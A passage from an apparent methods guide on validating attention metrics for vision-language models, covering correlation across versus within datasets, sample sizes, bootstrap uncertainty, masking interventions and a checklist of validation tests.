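| Dataset 3 | 0.35 | 28 points | 0.45 | 22 points |

The dataset averages are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for the image share and 5, 15 and 25 points for the loss, so their correlation is 1. Within every dataset, however, the questions with the higher share depend less on the image. Pooling all six groups gives a correlation of 0.62 (own calculation), which describes neither pattern.

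This could happen if dataset 3 has short prompts and questions that can't be answered without the picture. The short prompts would raise the image share and the questions would raise the loss, so the two averages would rise together without either causing the other. Within a dataset, attention may depend on something else, such as clutter that attracts it without helping the model answer.

Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in their text-generation data. For novelty, the AI judge and the embedding distance correlated at 0.91 over the 60 averages and at 0.79 over individual responses, but at only 0.38 among responses to the same prompt. The measures agreed on which prompts and methods lead to novel texts, but much less on which of ten texts is the most novel. This drop isn't inevitable, since for diversity the correlations within prompts were about as high as those over all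 sets of responses.

A high correlation between dataset averages can justify using a metric to compare datasets, but not using it to warn a user that a particular answer ignores the picture. To justify such a warning, the researcher needs the correlation or AUROC within each dataset, and ideally within each type of question.

#### How many models, datasets and questions

Three models are too few, since a useless metric would rank them correctly by chance one time in six. With more models, even an imperfect match can be convincing. The 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 runs from −0.05 to 0.89 with 10 models and from 0.21 to 0.82 with 20. A study needs about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6, and nearly 50 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.4 (own calculations).

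These figures assume independent models. Models built on the same language model are not independent, so 20 is a minimum, and the models should come from as many families as possible.

The number of datasets limits how well a study can estimate the agreement ICC. In the worked example, the standard deviation between datasets is 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.63 because there are three datasets. With ten, the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.18 (own calculation, assuming a normal distribution). Ten datasets is therefore a reasonable target for claims about absolute values. They should differ in task, prompt length and how much the answers depend on the image.

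Each dataset also needs enough questions to measure how much accuracy a model loses without the image. If removing the image turns 20% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 15 points, with a margin of error of about ±9 points for 100 questions and ±3 for 1,000 (own calculation). 100 questions would therefore be too few to reliably distinguish model C's loss of 12 points from model B's loss of 5.

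#### Giving the uncertainty

According to Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The bootstrap is a practical way to estimate uncertainty for attention metrics. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. After doing this several thousand times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

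The researcher's most important choice is which units to redraw. Redrawing questions, while keeping those about the same picture together, gives the uncertainty for these models on these datasets. A claim about new models also requires redrawing models or, better, whole model families. In one analysis, Chen and colleagues similarly redraw both the instructions given to the model and the test prompts. In their main comparison they redraw only prompts, and they say that the intervals don't include variation from repeating their search or the judging. With fewer than about ten datasets, redrawing datasets tends to give intervals that are too narrow, and reporting every dataset's result is more honest.

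The outcome labels can be noisy too. If an AI judge decides which captions contain hallucinations, its errors may make a good metric look poor. Chen and colleagues had five AI judges score the same texts, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.65 for novelty but only 0.39 for diversity. They also point out that agreement between judges suggests consistency, not correctness, so people need to check some of the labels.

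### Intervening

Prediction may be enough for a warning system, but a claim that the metric measures how the model works also requires an intervention. The researcher can group the heads by metric score, mask each group's attention to the image, and check whether masking higher-scoring groups causes larger losses. This is more informative than comparing the top heads with the rest, because users of a metric usually care about differences in the middle of the range too.

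Each group needs many sets of matched random heads as a control. Kadir and Sonntag also matched the random heads by how much attention they send to the image, and the selected and random heads still differed in necessity. This additional matching separates a general tendency to attend to images from whatever the selection is supposed to capture.

If the metric is meant to describe a whole model, the intervention should weaken attention to the image in several steps, with image reliance measured after each. Reliance should fall as the image's share of attention falls. If reliance stays constant while the image's share at the last token drops, the image information probably reaches the answer through the question's words, and the metric should use a different attention source.

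### Stating the limits of the claim

The claim should not go beyond what was tested. A defensible claim might read: "Across 20 open-weight models answering questions about single photographs with one-word answers, models with a higher share of attention from the question's words to the image lost more accuracy when the image was removed (correlation 0.6, 95% interval 0.21 to 0.82)." This names the models, the task and the attention source, and specifies that the correlation is across models. It doesn't cover individual answers, long written reasoning or models whose weights are not public.

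The claim also expires. It needs a new test when the architecture changes or when developers start training models to score well on the metric. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item. For attention metrics, such a checklist could look like this:

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Split halves | The average doesn't depend on which questions the sample happens to include | What the metric measures; whether values for single answers repeat |
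| Reworded prompts and resized images | The metric ignores changes that should not matter | Whether it responds to changes that should |
| Other formulas, layers and attention sources | The conclusion doesn't hinge on one arbitrary choice | Flaws that all versions share |
| Ranking ICC over datasets | Models keep their relative positions | Whether the ranking matches their behaviour; whether a threshold carries over |
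| Agreement ICC over datasets | Values are comparable between datasets | Whether the datasets should have differed |
| Randomised weights | The metric depends on what the model learned | Whether it depends on the image |
| Blank, shuffled or swapped images | The metric responds to image content or to its link with the question | Whether the model's answers respond too |
| Matched token counts | Differences don't come from the length of the input | Other differences in layout, such as the position of the image |
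| Prediction on unseen datasets | The metric predicts the behaviour at the level tested | Causes; other levels; other kinds of model |
| Masking with matched random heads | The answers depend on the measured connections | Whether the size of the metric reflects the degree of reliance; indirect routes |
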